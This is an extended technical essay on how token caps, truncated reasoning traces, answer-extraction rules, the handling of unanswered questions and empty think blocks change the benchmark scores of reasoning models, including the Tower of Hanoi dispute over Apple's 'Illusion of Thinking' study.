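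Much of the dispute concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The model had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use at most 64,000 tokens.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the failures came from the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk puzzle needs 4,095 moves and roughly 41,000 tokens, which fits within the token cap. A 13-disk puzzle needs 8,191 moves and roughly 82,000 tokens, so no model could have written out a full solution to it, or to any larger puzzle, under that cap.

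The reply also found a plain mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the test counted every response to it as a failure.

Both points are correct, and Apple's revised version leaves out Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But Hanoi accuracy had already collapsed at seven or eight disks, which weakens the reply. Those puzzles take 127 and 255 moves, and the final list of moves takes at most about 2,600 tokens.

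An earlier draft of the reply explained this by assuming that a model rewrites the whole list at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models don't do that, and Lawsen withdrew the assumption and acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit.

The reply then argued instead that models cut their lists short to avoid a very long output. Someone repeating the experiment had posted model responses that included this explanation. Either this or an output cap could explain an incomplete list, but not a wrong move near the start of one. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first error came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks. These early errors are the best evidence in the exchange, and they count against truncation as the main cause.

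Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. The models provided one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm figure. The test shows that the models could produce the standard method, but not that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves without an error, which is what Apple had tested. When the Apple team put the method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

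Apple's team kept only the samples that followed the requested response format. Depending on how many responses this removed, the published accuracy may cover only part of what the models wrote.

### What the replications found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Hanoi test with Gemini 2.5 Pro but asked for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the position the last one had reached, so no single response had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. This suggests that output length was not the main problem, though there were only 10 trials for each number of disks.

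*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also concludes that tokens were not the main constraint. Its tests used up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no response was truncated.

River Crossing results were very different once the puzzles had solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. A larger boat makes the puzzle much easier, and adding pairs then mostly adds repetition, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

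The unsolvable puzzles don't account for all of Apple's River Crossing result. The models it tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Gemini had little difficulty with puzzles of that size. The two teams tested different models, so the early failures may reflect the models Apple chose more than reasoning models in general.

If tokens didn't run out at eight disks, something else has to explain the collapse. A fairly dull possibility is that small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 to the power of the number of moves:

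| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

On a chart this would look like a sudden breakdown, although the model is exactly as reliable on each move with 10 disks as with five. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a version of this idea. It asked models for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled to keep them from reciting a memorized solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as the error model predicted, and the paper attributes the collapse to accumulated small errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) also treats the puzzle as a test of reliability and leaves open whether the failures are evidence about "real" reasoning.

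Accumulating errors don't obviously explain why the traces became shorter near the point of collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate wouldn't predict this, though it might happen by chance in a small sample.

Token limits explain the Hanoi failures above 12 disks, and the River Crossing failures from six pairs up happened because those puzzles were impossible to solve. But at around eight disks, early-2025 models really did fail to carry out a long procedure without a mistake. We can't tell from the puzzle scores whether these failures amount to an "illusion of thinking", which is a much bigger claim.

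### Choosing a cap and reporting it

The cap also affects models other than Qwen and tasks other than puzzles. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, lowered the output cap for several reasoning models on competition math and found that accuracy fell by amounts that varied with the model and the problem set. Applying the same low cap to two models can therefore change their ranking as well as their scores.

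Verma's rule is to calibrate the cap before the main run. The evaluator sets aside some questions, raises the cap until almost no responses hit it, and picks a value whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the plateau. The evaluator then confirms the choice on a separate set of questions. A new model, prompt, task or reasoning mode needs a new calibration.

In the GSM8K sweep, accuracy levels off at about 93.2%. With a cap of 512 tokens, it is 1.14 points lower, which is close enough if the evaluator tolerates a two-point loss. An evaluator who tolerates only one point should use a cap of 1,024. When comparing models, it makes sense to find the cap each one needs and use the highest for all of them.

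The calibration can be small. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random pilot samples of 50 GSM8K questions each and used them to predict accuracy at different caps, with a typical error of about 3.5 points. That is too rough for a published score, but good enough to show that a cap is far too low.

A generous cap can also add few tokens, since a response that finishes early doesn't use the rest. When Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens. Only seven of the 1,319 answers changed, and none went from wrong to right. But these responses were already short. With thinking on, a few looping traces could use many more tokens under a high cap, and the average would only partly reflect this.

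Verma asks for four length figures alongside every accuracy score:

- the token cap
- the distribution of actual response lengths, preferably the median and some high percentiles
- the share of responses that hit the cap
- the conditions that made generation stop

Evaluations of reasoning models should report the lengths of the trace and the answer separately where the format allows it. In the 256-token run with thinking on, this would have revealed the problem immediately, because the averages would have been 256 tokens of reasoning and zero tokens of answer.

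The share of responses that hit the cap can be low even when many traces are incomplete. The fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B would pass Verma's truncation check because nearly all of its truncated GSM8K responses stopped before reaching the cap. An evaluator therefore also needs to count the think blocks that never close.

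## How do answer extraction and the treatment of unanswered questions change the score?

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the program that extracts its answers. To measure the program's effect, Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, then scored the saved text with three extractors.

| Extractor | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
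| Number after the marker `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign | 720 | 54.59% |

The text was identical in all three rows, so the 35.78-point spread comes entirely from the extractors. The marker rule missed answers when a response continued past the marker and gave its final number later. The phrase rule often matched an intermediate calculation. On the bus question, this would mean extracting the 33 in "48 - 15 = 33" instead of the 42.

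The last-number rule did best here, but it fails when a response gives another number after its answer. If a response ends "so 42 people are on board, 6 fewer than the original 48", the rule returns 48 instead of 42. Verma recommends checking any extractor against a sample of responses that a person has labeled, and using the same extractor for every model in a comparison.

A strict extractor can also count solved problems as unanswered. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) scored the MATH-500 outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model without instruction training, in two ways. Accuracy was 54.92% with a mathematical checker that parsed each output, but 37.36% when only the last boxed expression counted, because 36.50% of the outputs then had no usable answer. If the two methods agreed on all the other outputs, the model had solved about 48% of the problems that the strict method treated as unanswered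 (17.56 / 36.50).

The error can be larger when an evaluator samples several responses and takes a majority vote. Suppose three of eight responses are unreadable, two give 42, and the other three each give a different wrong number. If the program ignores the unreadable responses, 42 wins, but if it counts them as three votes for the same wrong answer, that answer wins. *Which Answers Agree?* found that this choice changed voting accuracy by up to 49.11 points on a set of outputs of which 22.64% were invalid, but by at most 0.30 points on two science benchmarks with few invalid outputs.

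Answer extraction and the treatment of unanswered questions have little effect on the score of a model that reliably follows the requested format. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5-mini scored 97.5% with each of three parsers, including a strict one.

Some multiple-choice tests skip extraction and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D as its next token. Verma tried this on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with a model recorded as Qwen3-14B. The model scored 77.20% when it generated an answer and the letter was read from that answer. It scored 21.10%, worse than guessing, when the letter probabilities were compared at the first position after the chat template, apparently because it didn't reliably start its reply with a letter. The same switch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6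 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. Reasoning models should be especially affected, since their first token is normally a think tag or the first word of a trace.

### Answers found in unfinished traces

The last-number rule can credit a model for an answer it never gave, such as the 42 in the truncated bus response. This must be how Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% in Verma's run with thinking on and a 256-token cap, since its responses contained no answer tokens.

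The rule also complicates a comparison from the previous section. With thinking on and a 512-token cap, Nie and colleagues reported 56.9% for Qwen3-8B and 18.4% for Qwen3.5-27B. For the 8B model, they fell back on the last number in the cut-off text. For 99.3% of the 27B model's responses, their results list a different method, a short extra generation to obtain an answer. Both methods help a model that runs out of tokens, but we have no reason to expect them to help equally, so some of the 38.5-point gap may come from the difference in extraction methods.

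Whether an unfinished response should get credit depends on the purpose of the test. A user who received the bus response would not have an answer. A researcher who wants to know if the model can do the arithmetic might reasonably count the 42, but would also have to accept some responses in which an intermediate number matches the correct answer by chance.

Truncated and unanswered responses are different categories. A response is unanswered if the extractor finds no gradable answer in it, and the answer rate is the share of responses in which it finds one. In one run by Bahuguna, 29.05% of responses hit the token cap but only 10.69% were unanswered, so at least 18% were cut off and still contained a gradable answer.

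### Parsers and missing tags

Removing the trace before extraction prevents accidental credit only if the parser recognizes the text as a trace. Qwen's sample code passes an unfinished trace to the extractor as the answer, while a server that puts the trace in a separate field would leave the answer field empty or nearly empty. If the extractor takes the last number it finds, the same unfinished response could score 1 with Qwen's code but would score 0 with the server.

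Serving software can also change a score in other ways. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which a distilled reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs, with the same weights, prompts and decoding settings. The causes included default settings and small numerical differences, so think-block parsing may account for little of that spread.

A parser that looks for both tags in the output fails in a particularly misleading way when the prompt template has already supplied the opening one:

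| Output after a supplied opening tag | Parser that needs both tags | Parser that knows the template |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, closing tag, answer | Missing | Valid |
| Closing tag at once, then answer | Missing | Empty |
| Trace that stops before a closing tag | Missing | Truncated |

The first two rows might not affect accuracy, because a search for the last box would still find the answer, but they would badly distort a report on whether the model reasons.

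A related problem might explain an odd result from Twist and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, 42.6% of Llama-R1-8B's chemistry responses had missing think blocks and none had truncated ones. Only 7 of the 109 responses with missing blocks (about 6%) were correct.

That accuracy is very low for a model that only left out the tags. It looks more like the accuracy of Nemotron-7B's truncated responses, none of which were correct. Nemotron-7B was cut off on 27.0% of the same questions, so a truncation rate of exactly zero for Llama-R1-8B is surprising.

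Many of the 109 could be truncated traces mislabeled as missing. If the prompt supplied the opening tag, a trace that ran out of tokens would contain no tags. A parser that accepted a lone closing tag as the end of a valid trace, but needed an opening tag to recognize a truncated one, would produce this pattern of valid and missing blocks with none labeled truncated.

This is an inference from the rates, not a claim by Twist and colleagues, and there is evidence against it. Their parser, ThinkPack, recognized truncated traces from Olmo-3-7B, whose template supplies the opening tag, and it matched human labels on all 100 outputs they checked. Llama-R1-8B may also have left out the tags and then failed to put its answers in the required box. The lengths of the 109 responses would probably show which explanation is right. If most of them ended at the token limit, they were overflows, and a higher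 limit might have recovered some of the answers.

A rate of zero can also come from the order in which a program applies its labels. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested models that handle text and images, using a program that checked for loops and truncation before it checked whether the answer was readable. For Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on, the program labeled 0.0% of the movie-genre responses unreadable, but 77.7% had already been labeled as looping or truncated and never reached that check. Javadov et al. therefore also report unreadable responses as a share of the finished ones.

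Their parser was strict as well. One Gemma model wrote "Plot alone:" where the prompt had specified "PLOT_ALONE:", and the parser rejected it.

### Four treatments of an unanswered question

Evaluators usually count a response as wrong if the extractor finds no answer in it. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states this rule for malformed, empty and unreadable outputs. Evaluators can instead exclude these responses, rerun them with a larger token cap, or force the model to answer from the reasoning trace it has already produced.

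Three of these can be compared on the same run from one of Nie and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-8B first tried each of the 500 MATH-500 problems without thinking and finished 216. It then tried the other 284 with thinking on and a cap of 4,096 tokens. It finished 127 of those, and the cap cut off the remaining 157.

For each of these 157 problems, the software gave the unfinished trace back to the model with thinking off and a separate token budget for the answer. The model got 81 of them right (51.6%). It got 370 of all 500 problems right (74.0%), so it must have got 289 right out of the 343 problems where it finished its trace.

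| Treatment of the 157 cut-off problems | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 289 / 500 | 57.8% |
| Exclude | 289 / 343 | 84.3% |
| Force an answer | 370 / 500 | 74.0% |

The scores span more than 26 points. Only the forced score was published; the other two follow from it.

Counting unanswered questions as wrong has the advantage of keeping the set of questions fixed. This method suits a test of accuracy under a stated cap, but not a test of ability.

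### Why exclusion raises the score

Excluding unanswered questions amounts to assuming the model would have got them right as often as the answered ones. In Nie and colleagues' run, the model got 84.3% of the finished problems right but 51.6% of the cut-off ones, even after the extra answer step. Some of that gap may come from having only a partial trace. But harder problems also tend to need longer traces, so excluding the cut-off problems removes hard ones disproportionately.

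The size of the increase is easy to work out. Let N be the number of questions, k the number answered correctly, and u the number unanswered. Exclusion changes the score from k / N to k / (N − u), so

increase = k / (N − u) − k / N = (u / N) × k / (N − u).

Excluding unanswered questions, instead of counting them as wrong, raises the score by the unanswered share times the accuracy on answered questions. Since that accuracy can't exceed 100%, the increase can't exceed the unanswered share.

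In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-5 add binary numbers of up to 128 bits with medium reasoning effort, and marked an answer correct only if every bit was right. Depending on the task format, 3% to 25% of responses ran out of tokens, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 points at some intermediate lengths.

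By the formula, at least 58% of the responses at that length must have been unanswered, far more than the overall rates suggest, so the original score there can't have been above 42%. Altabaa and colleagues graded each task as easy or hard by whether a model reached 90% at the largest size. The choice changed none of these grades, so it didn't affect the study's conclusions, but it would have greatly changed a plot of accuracy against length.

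In extreme cases, excluding unusable responses leaves almost nothing to score. Javadov and colleagues limited each response to 8,192 tokens. In the worst condition, Qwen3.5-4B with thinking on produced usable output for 0.6% of the movie descriptions, about 4 out of 625, and Qwen3.5-9B for 2.2%, about 14. They used non-thinking mode for their main results and repeated the analysis with thinking on only for two Gemma models whose responses were mostly usable.

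Excluding responses without a valid answer is reasonable when a study examines the content of the answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question agree. On a test with four options, one model appeared to give 20 different answers until Althoubi removed the responses that didn't match any option. Counting those responses as wrong answers would have made the model's errors look more varied than they were. Althoubi still published an answer rate beside every accuracy figure.

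### Rerunning with a larger cap

Rerunning a model with a larger token cap replaces assumptions about missing answers with actual answers. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 512 GSM8K questions with caps of 256 and 1,024 tokens. With the larger cap, 197 answers changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 38.5 percentage points.

In Verma's runs, the model always picked the most probable next token, so the longer response should mostly repeat the shorter one and then continue. If the model instead samples its tokens at random, rerunning only the unanswered questions gives it a fresh attempt at those questions, and the result is no longer pass@1 at either cap. The evaluator can avoid this by continuing the saved text from where it stopped, or by rerunning every question at the larger cap.

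A larger cap does not prevent early stops such as those of the fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B, and it can cost too much. Bahuguna wanted an answer rate of 99.5% when trying to repeat a result on a second model. A statistical fit to the first 1,253 responses indicated that this would require a cap of about 41,000 tokens and cost $4.19, but only $1.16 of the budget was left.

### Forcing an answer

Nie and colleagues' system with a separate answer budget scored 74.0%, 2.2 points more than a system without one (71.8%). Both systems made a first attempt without thinking. Ordinary thinking with a 4,096-token cap scored 71.0%, but it lacked that first attempt, so the three-point gap cannot be attributed to the answer budget alone. The 95% confidence interval for the 74.0% runs from 70.0% to 77.7%, which includes both lower scores.

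A second version provides better evidence. It allowed more tokens for the answer and a retry if the model didn't give a clear one. It scored 78.8%, against 72.4% for the matching system without the separate budget. It solved 63 problems that the other system missed, and missed 31 that the other solved. The extra tokens may also have let the model solve more of the problem in the answer step, in which case the forced answer doesn't show how much the model had already worked out in the trace.

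Studies disagree about how useful a partial trace is. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) truncated finished traces that a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation had written for MATH-500, then added a sentence saying that the model had enough information to give its final answer. With the first 75% of the trace, the model kept more than 90% of its originally correct answers. It kept about three-quarters of them with half the trace, and nearly half with a quarter of the trace. Some answers that had been wrong with the full trace became right.

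Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report almost the opposite in *Broken Chains*. When they limited DeepSeek-V3.2 to half the tokens it normally used on competition math, it scored 17% with reasoning and 53% when told to answer directly. They suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads a model. Grok 4.1, by contrast, scored 80–90% with 30% of its usual tokens.

The two experiments may not measure the same thing. Han and colleagues asked for an answer after the cut. Su and colleagues describe a token limit but no such request, so some of DeepSeek-V3.2's low score could come from responses that ended before giving any answer. In that case, the 17% would partly reflect ordinary truncation and wouldn't show that the partial reasoning did harm.

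Han and colleagues' figures also come from conditions that favor forcing. Their traces had all finished, and the percentages cover only problems that the model had solved with the full trace. A trace that hits a cap may come from a problem that the model was far from solving.

Nie and colleagues tested 106 MATH-500 problems that the model hadn't finished either without thinking or with its thinking capped at 1,024 tokens. When forced to answer from the cut-off reasoning, the model was right 35.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% when software searched the cut-off text for an answer. Partial traces evidently contain some usable work, but a forced answer can't replace the one the model would have given if it had finished.

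### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who can't rerun or force the missing answers can still work out how much they could matter. At worst, the model would have got every unanswered question wrong. At best, it would have got them all right. The score it would have had with no unanswered questions must therefore satisfy

k / N ≤ score ≤ (k + u) / N.

The lower bound is the usual score, which counts unanswered questions as wrong, and the upper bound counts them as right. The exclusion score, which leaves them out, always falls between the two. It equals the upper bound only if every answered question was right or no question went unanswered.

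*Semantic Apertures* (2026) uses these bounds for an image recognition test with 500 images. One response from a GPT model never arrived because of a technical failure, so the model's accuracy on one task lies between 51.4% and 51.6%. Responses that arrived but broke the format count as wrong under both bounds. This distinction is sensible because breaking the format is a mistake by the model, whereas a failed connection isn't evidence of how well it performs.

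Truncated responses are harder to classify. They belong in u if the aim is to estimate the model's ability when it has enough tokens to finish, but not if the cap is part of the test or the model was stuck in a loop and would never have finished.

Suppose a model answers 184 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and gets 71 right. Its score is 71/198 = 35.9% if the 14 unanswered questions count as wrong and 71/184 = 38.6% if they are excluded. If it had answered all 14 correctly, it would have scored 85/198 = 42.9%. Each question has four options, so random guesses on the 14 would add 3.5 correct answers on average and raise the score to 37.6%.

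Suppose a second model answers all 198 questions and gets 78 right, or 39.4%. It leads by 3.5 points if the first model's unanswered questions count as wrong, and by 0.8 if they are excluded. At the first model's upper bound, it trails by 3.5 points. The first model's answer rate of 93% is therefore too low to tell which model is better, even before allowing for chance in the choice of questions.

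In Nie and colleagues' run, the bounds before forcing would have been 57.8% and 89.2%. The forced score of 74.0% is near the middle, which suggests that the lower bound was far too pessimistic and the upper bound far too optimistic. Bounds this wide can't support a ranking, but they show that the missing answers need attention first.

### Comparing models with different answer rates

Comparing two models at the same token cap isn't necessarily fair. At a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.5% of the time in Bahuguna's tests. Bahuguna extrapolates, with no samples to support the figure, that MiniMax-M2.7 would have answered only about 26% of the time at that cap because it writes much longer responses. Accuracy on the answered questions would then measure Qwen2.5-7B on nearly the whole test, but MiniMax-M2.7 only on the questions it could finish within the cap.

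Bahuguna's rule is to treat two conditions as comparable when their answer rates match, even if that requires different token caps, and to publish the answer rate next to every accuracy figure. The rule disqualified one of Bahuguna's own results, an attempted repeat on a second model that was cut short when the money ran out. A trial of 32 responses at a cap of 6,144 tokens had suggested that the model would answer every question and never hit the cap, but its answer rate in the main run was 89.3%.

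The trial used the first eight problems in the dataset, and responses to the other problems were 1.7 times as long. Bahuguna declined to score the run because the answered responses were disproportionately those that finished fastest. Choosing the trial problems at random would have made such a large error less likely.

Matching answer rates is a useful minimum, but it isn't enough. Two models could each answer 65% of the questions and leave out different ones. The bounds on each model's accuracy would also be 35 points apart, so either could be much more accurate than the other. The comparison is much safer when both rates are close to 100%, or at least when the unanswered shares are small compared with the gap between the scores.

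## How can a score hold steady or rise when reasoning disappears?

When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers with empty think blocks, its chemistry accuracy nearly doubled and its reasoning traces disappeared.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 28.9% | 54.1% |
| Valid trace (VR) | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Empty block | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Truncated block | 27.0% | 0.0% |

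Two of the other three models changed in much the same way. After training without a think block, Nemotron-7B's score rose from 34.0% to 53.5% and Llama-R1-8B's from 32.4% to 54.5%. Almost none of their chemistry responses still had a valid trace.

The two Qwen3-8B scores come from different ways of answering. The original model reasons at length and often fails to finish, while the fine-tuned one closes its think block immediately, then writes an explanation and an answer, as in its training examples. This may well be a success, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the model's way of answering has changed.

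### How much of the gain is learning?

The fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer this kind of chemistry question better. It also stopped unfinished traces from lowering the score, because an empty block is already closed and can't be truncated.

The original model finished its trace on 187 of the 256 questions and got 74 of those right. The other 69 responses were truncated, and none of them scored. If the model could have solved none of the 69 with room to finish, its 28.9% is a fair baseline. If it could have solved them all, the baseline should be 55.9%. These worst-case bounds put the gain anywhere between

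54.1 − 55.9 = −1.8 points and 54.1 − 28.9 = +25.2 points.

This range comes from combining rates that Twist and colleagues published, though they don't give the range themselves. It doesn't account for the margin of error of six or seven points on each score.

The bottom of the range, a gain of zero, is very unlikely. The original model would have had to solve about 93% of the truncated questions (25.2 / 27.0), but it solved only 39.6% of those it finished. If it had solved the truncated ones at that rate, the gain would be 14.5 points. The truncated questions were probably harder, so the gain is more likely to be between 14.5 and 25.2 points. If the truncated traces were loops that would never have ended, the gain is 25.2 points.

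*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* reports a higher baseline for the same model, 41.3% on chemistry questions from the same benchmark, averaged over 16 samples per question. The gain over that baseline would be 12.8 points. The settings differ and the questions may too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 28.9% understates what the untrained model could do.

The most useful extra test would run the original model on the same 256 questions with thinking turned off. If it scored 45%, then 16.1 points of the gain would come from answering directly and 9.1 from the fine-tuning. Continuing the 69 truncated responses under a higher cap would also narrow the range by replacing the assumption about them with answers.

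### When accuracy favors the model without traces

Twist and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with the empty block masked out of the loss, and it scored 42.8% on chemistry. The model with no traces scored 11.3 points higher, so a team choosing between the two on accuracy alone would pick it.

When the masked version produced a valid trace, it was right 52.5% of the time. Most of the gap came from the 18.2% of its responses that were truncated. If it had solved those questions as often as the others, it would have scored about 52.5% overall, too close to the 54.1% scored by the model without traces to distinguish with this many questions. To match that score, it would have needed to solve about 62% of the truncated questions, so the model without traces may still be slightly better. The 11.3-point lead is real under the study's cap, but it is poor evidence that the masked version has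 less knowledge of chemistry or reasons badly.

The masked version's result also suggests that some of the learning was genuine. Its accuracy on valid responses was 12.9 points above the original model's, even though it finished a larger share of the questions.

### Equal scores from different models

Llama-R1-8B produced nearly identical scores on GSM8K after two kinds of chemistry training:

| | Accuracy | Valid trace | Accuracy with a valid trace |
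|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.9% | 93.8% | 89.2% |
| Trained without a block | 69.9% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| Trained with an empty block | 70.1% | 100.0% | 70.1% |

The two fine-tuned versions scored within 0.2 points of each other, a difference far too small to mean anything, even though one left out its reasoning trace on 41.4% of the questions and the other always included it.

Splitting the score by state implies that the version without a block got about 61% of those trace-free questions right. The model could often solve grade-school problems without a detectable trace, which kept its score up.

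The other version lost nearly 16 points even though all its traces were complete, so the valid reasoning rate isn't enough on its own. Either the reasoning or the answers that followed got worse, and restoring missing tags wouldn't fix that. A developer who saw only the two accuracy figures would have no reason to look for different problems in the two models.

### "Non-thinking" scores that include a lot of working

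The reverse error is to treat a score obtained with an empty block as the model's accuracy without reasoning, when the model may still reason in its visible response. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off on the AIME 2024 competition problems. It scored 24.0% and wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per response, despite the empty block. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, scored 6.7% and averaged 1,729 tokens.

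Wang and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-20B to check the outputs of three Qwen3 models with thinking off. It found reasoning outside the empty block in 92–100% of outputs, depending on the model and test. But the prompt in their worked example asks the model to "reason step by step", so an evaluator who combines that prompt with an empty block is requesting the reasoning that the block is meant to turn off.

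*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different rate using a different count, a search for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These appeared in 0.9% of the responses that a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation wrote after an empty block, on a set of mostly easier questions. The search detects second thoughts, so it misses responses that work through a problem in order without any.

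Lei and colleagues tried to remove the working altogether. They started each response with "The answer is" and an open answer box, so that the model had to answer first. Across three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average accuracy on open-ended math fell from 83.8% with thinking off to 32.8%. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 77.7% to 59.9%, and on yes/no questions from 83.9% to 74.7%.

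The 51-point drop on open-ended math probably overstates how much the working helped, because some models left the first answer box empty or unclosed and the scorer ignored any later correction. Even so, much of the original "non-thinking" score must have depended on text the models wrote before answering.

This matters when comparing models. Marie describes how Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3 version did with thinking off. The newer model is one of the "instruct" models that write out long working anyway, so the higher score doesn't show that it is better at answering directly. Marie recommends reporting the number of generated tokens next to the accuracy.

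### Is an empty block a failure if the answer is right?

A fine-tuned model that answers more chemistry questions correctly than before is arguably not broken just because its think blocks are empty. Most users want a correct answer, and an empty block usually gets them one sooner and for less money.

The best-known evidence for this view is *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, which tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on seven sets of math, coding and theorem-proving problems. On the AMC 2023 math competition, with about 700 tokens per response, the model scored 51.3% with a dummy think block and 28.9% with normal reasoning.

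That comparison largely reflects truncation. When a trace reached the 700-token limit, which is very low for this model, the software closed the think block and forced an answer. With around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning scored higher on single responses.

The tests without a token limit are more informative. On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, the dummy block matched normal reasoning with less than a third of the tokens. On the other five sets, it was behind when the model had one attempt per question. It caught up only on pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For n sampled responses of which c are correct,

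pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over questions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A high pass@k is valuable for formal proofs because a program can check every attempt and keep one that works. Other tasks need another way to choose among the attempts. The researchers chose using the model's own confidence. On a set of Olympiad math problems, the combined attempts scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for a single response with full reasoning. The attempts ran in parallel, so the wait was about a ninth as long.

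A model run "without thinking" may still reason in its answer. In one published example, a model prompted to answer directly without any thinking process wrote a 373-token worked solution after the dummy block. Normal reasoning took 6,099 tokens on the same problem. The study is good evidence that a model can often skip the long search, but not that it can answer without working through the problem.

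Models that learn when to reason provide stronger support. Zhang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model to leave the block empty whenever doing so didn't lower accuracy too much. On GSM8K, the trained model left the block empty in 99.6% of responses, and accuracy rose from 87.9% to 91.0%. The model is doing what its developers wanted, even though its valid reasoning rate would count as an almost complete collapse. *When2Think* (2026) also uses the empty block as one of two formats a model can choose.

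One way to tell such a choice from damage is to check which questions get empty blocks. The model from *AdaptThink* skipped its trace on 99.6% of GSM8K questions, 76.6% of the harder MATH-500 questions and 6.3% of AIME problems. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did roughly the opposite. Its blocks were all empty on chemistry, where the original model had got most questions wrong, but only 21.7% were empty on GSM8K, where the original had scored 95.3%. The fine-tuned model seems to have imitated its chemistry training data rather than skipped reasoning on the questions that didn't need it.

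### Easy questions can hide the loss

The case for empty blocks is weaker on harder problems. The table compares ordinary reasoning with an empty block, using results from Zhang and colleagues for the R1 distillation and from Wang and colleagues for Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Test | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Accuracy with empty block (%) | Tokens with reasoning | Tokens with empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
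| R1 distillation, 7B | GSM8K | 87.9 | 85.1 | 682 | 283 |
| R1 distillation, 7B | MATH-500 | 90.2 | 80.6 | 3,674 | 697 |
| R1 distillation, 7B | AIME 2024 | 53.5 | 24.2 | 10,306 | 1,929 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.8 | 82.9 | 4,384 | 958 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 59.1 | 47.9 | 7,451 | 1,365 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 24.0 | 11,395 | 4,062 |

The R1 distillation lost 2.8 points on GSM8K and 29.3 points on AIME 2024. An evaluator who tested it only on GSM8K might reasonably ignore the loss. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the drop there is uncertain, but both models lost more than half their accuracy on it.

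*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) found a similar pattern by letting a 7-billion-parameter model resume reasoning after starting without it. The model resumed on 81.5% of AIME problems, and its accuracy rose from 27.7% to 58.1%. On GSM8K, it resumed on only 0.3% of questions and still scored 91.0%.

A low token cap can also hide the loss. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with a cap of 4,096 tokens with thinking on and 2,048 with thinking off, and found that accuracy was only 2.6 points higher with thinking on. Wang and colleagues found a difference of 9.9 points in runs where the average response with thinking on was longer than 4,096 tokens.

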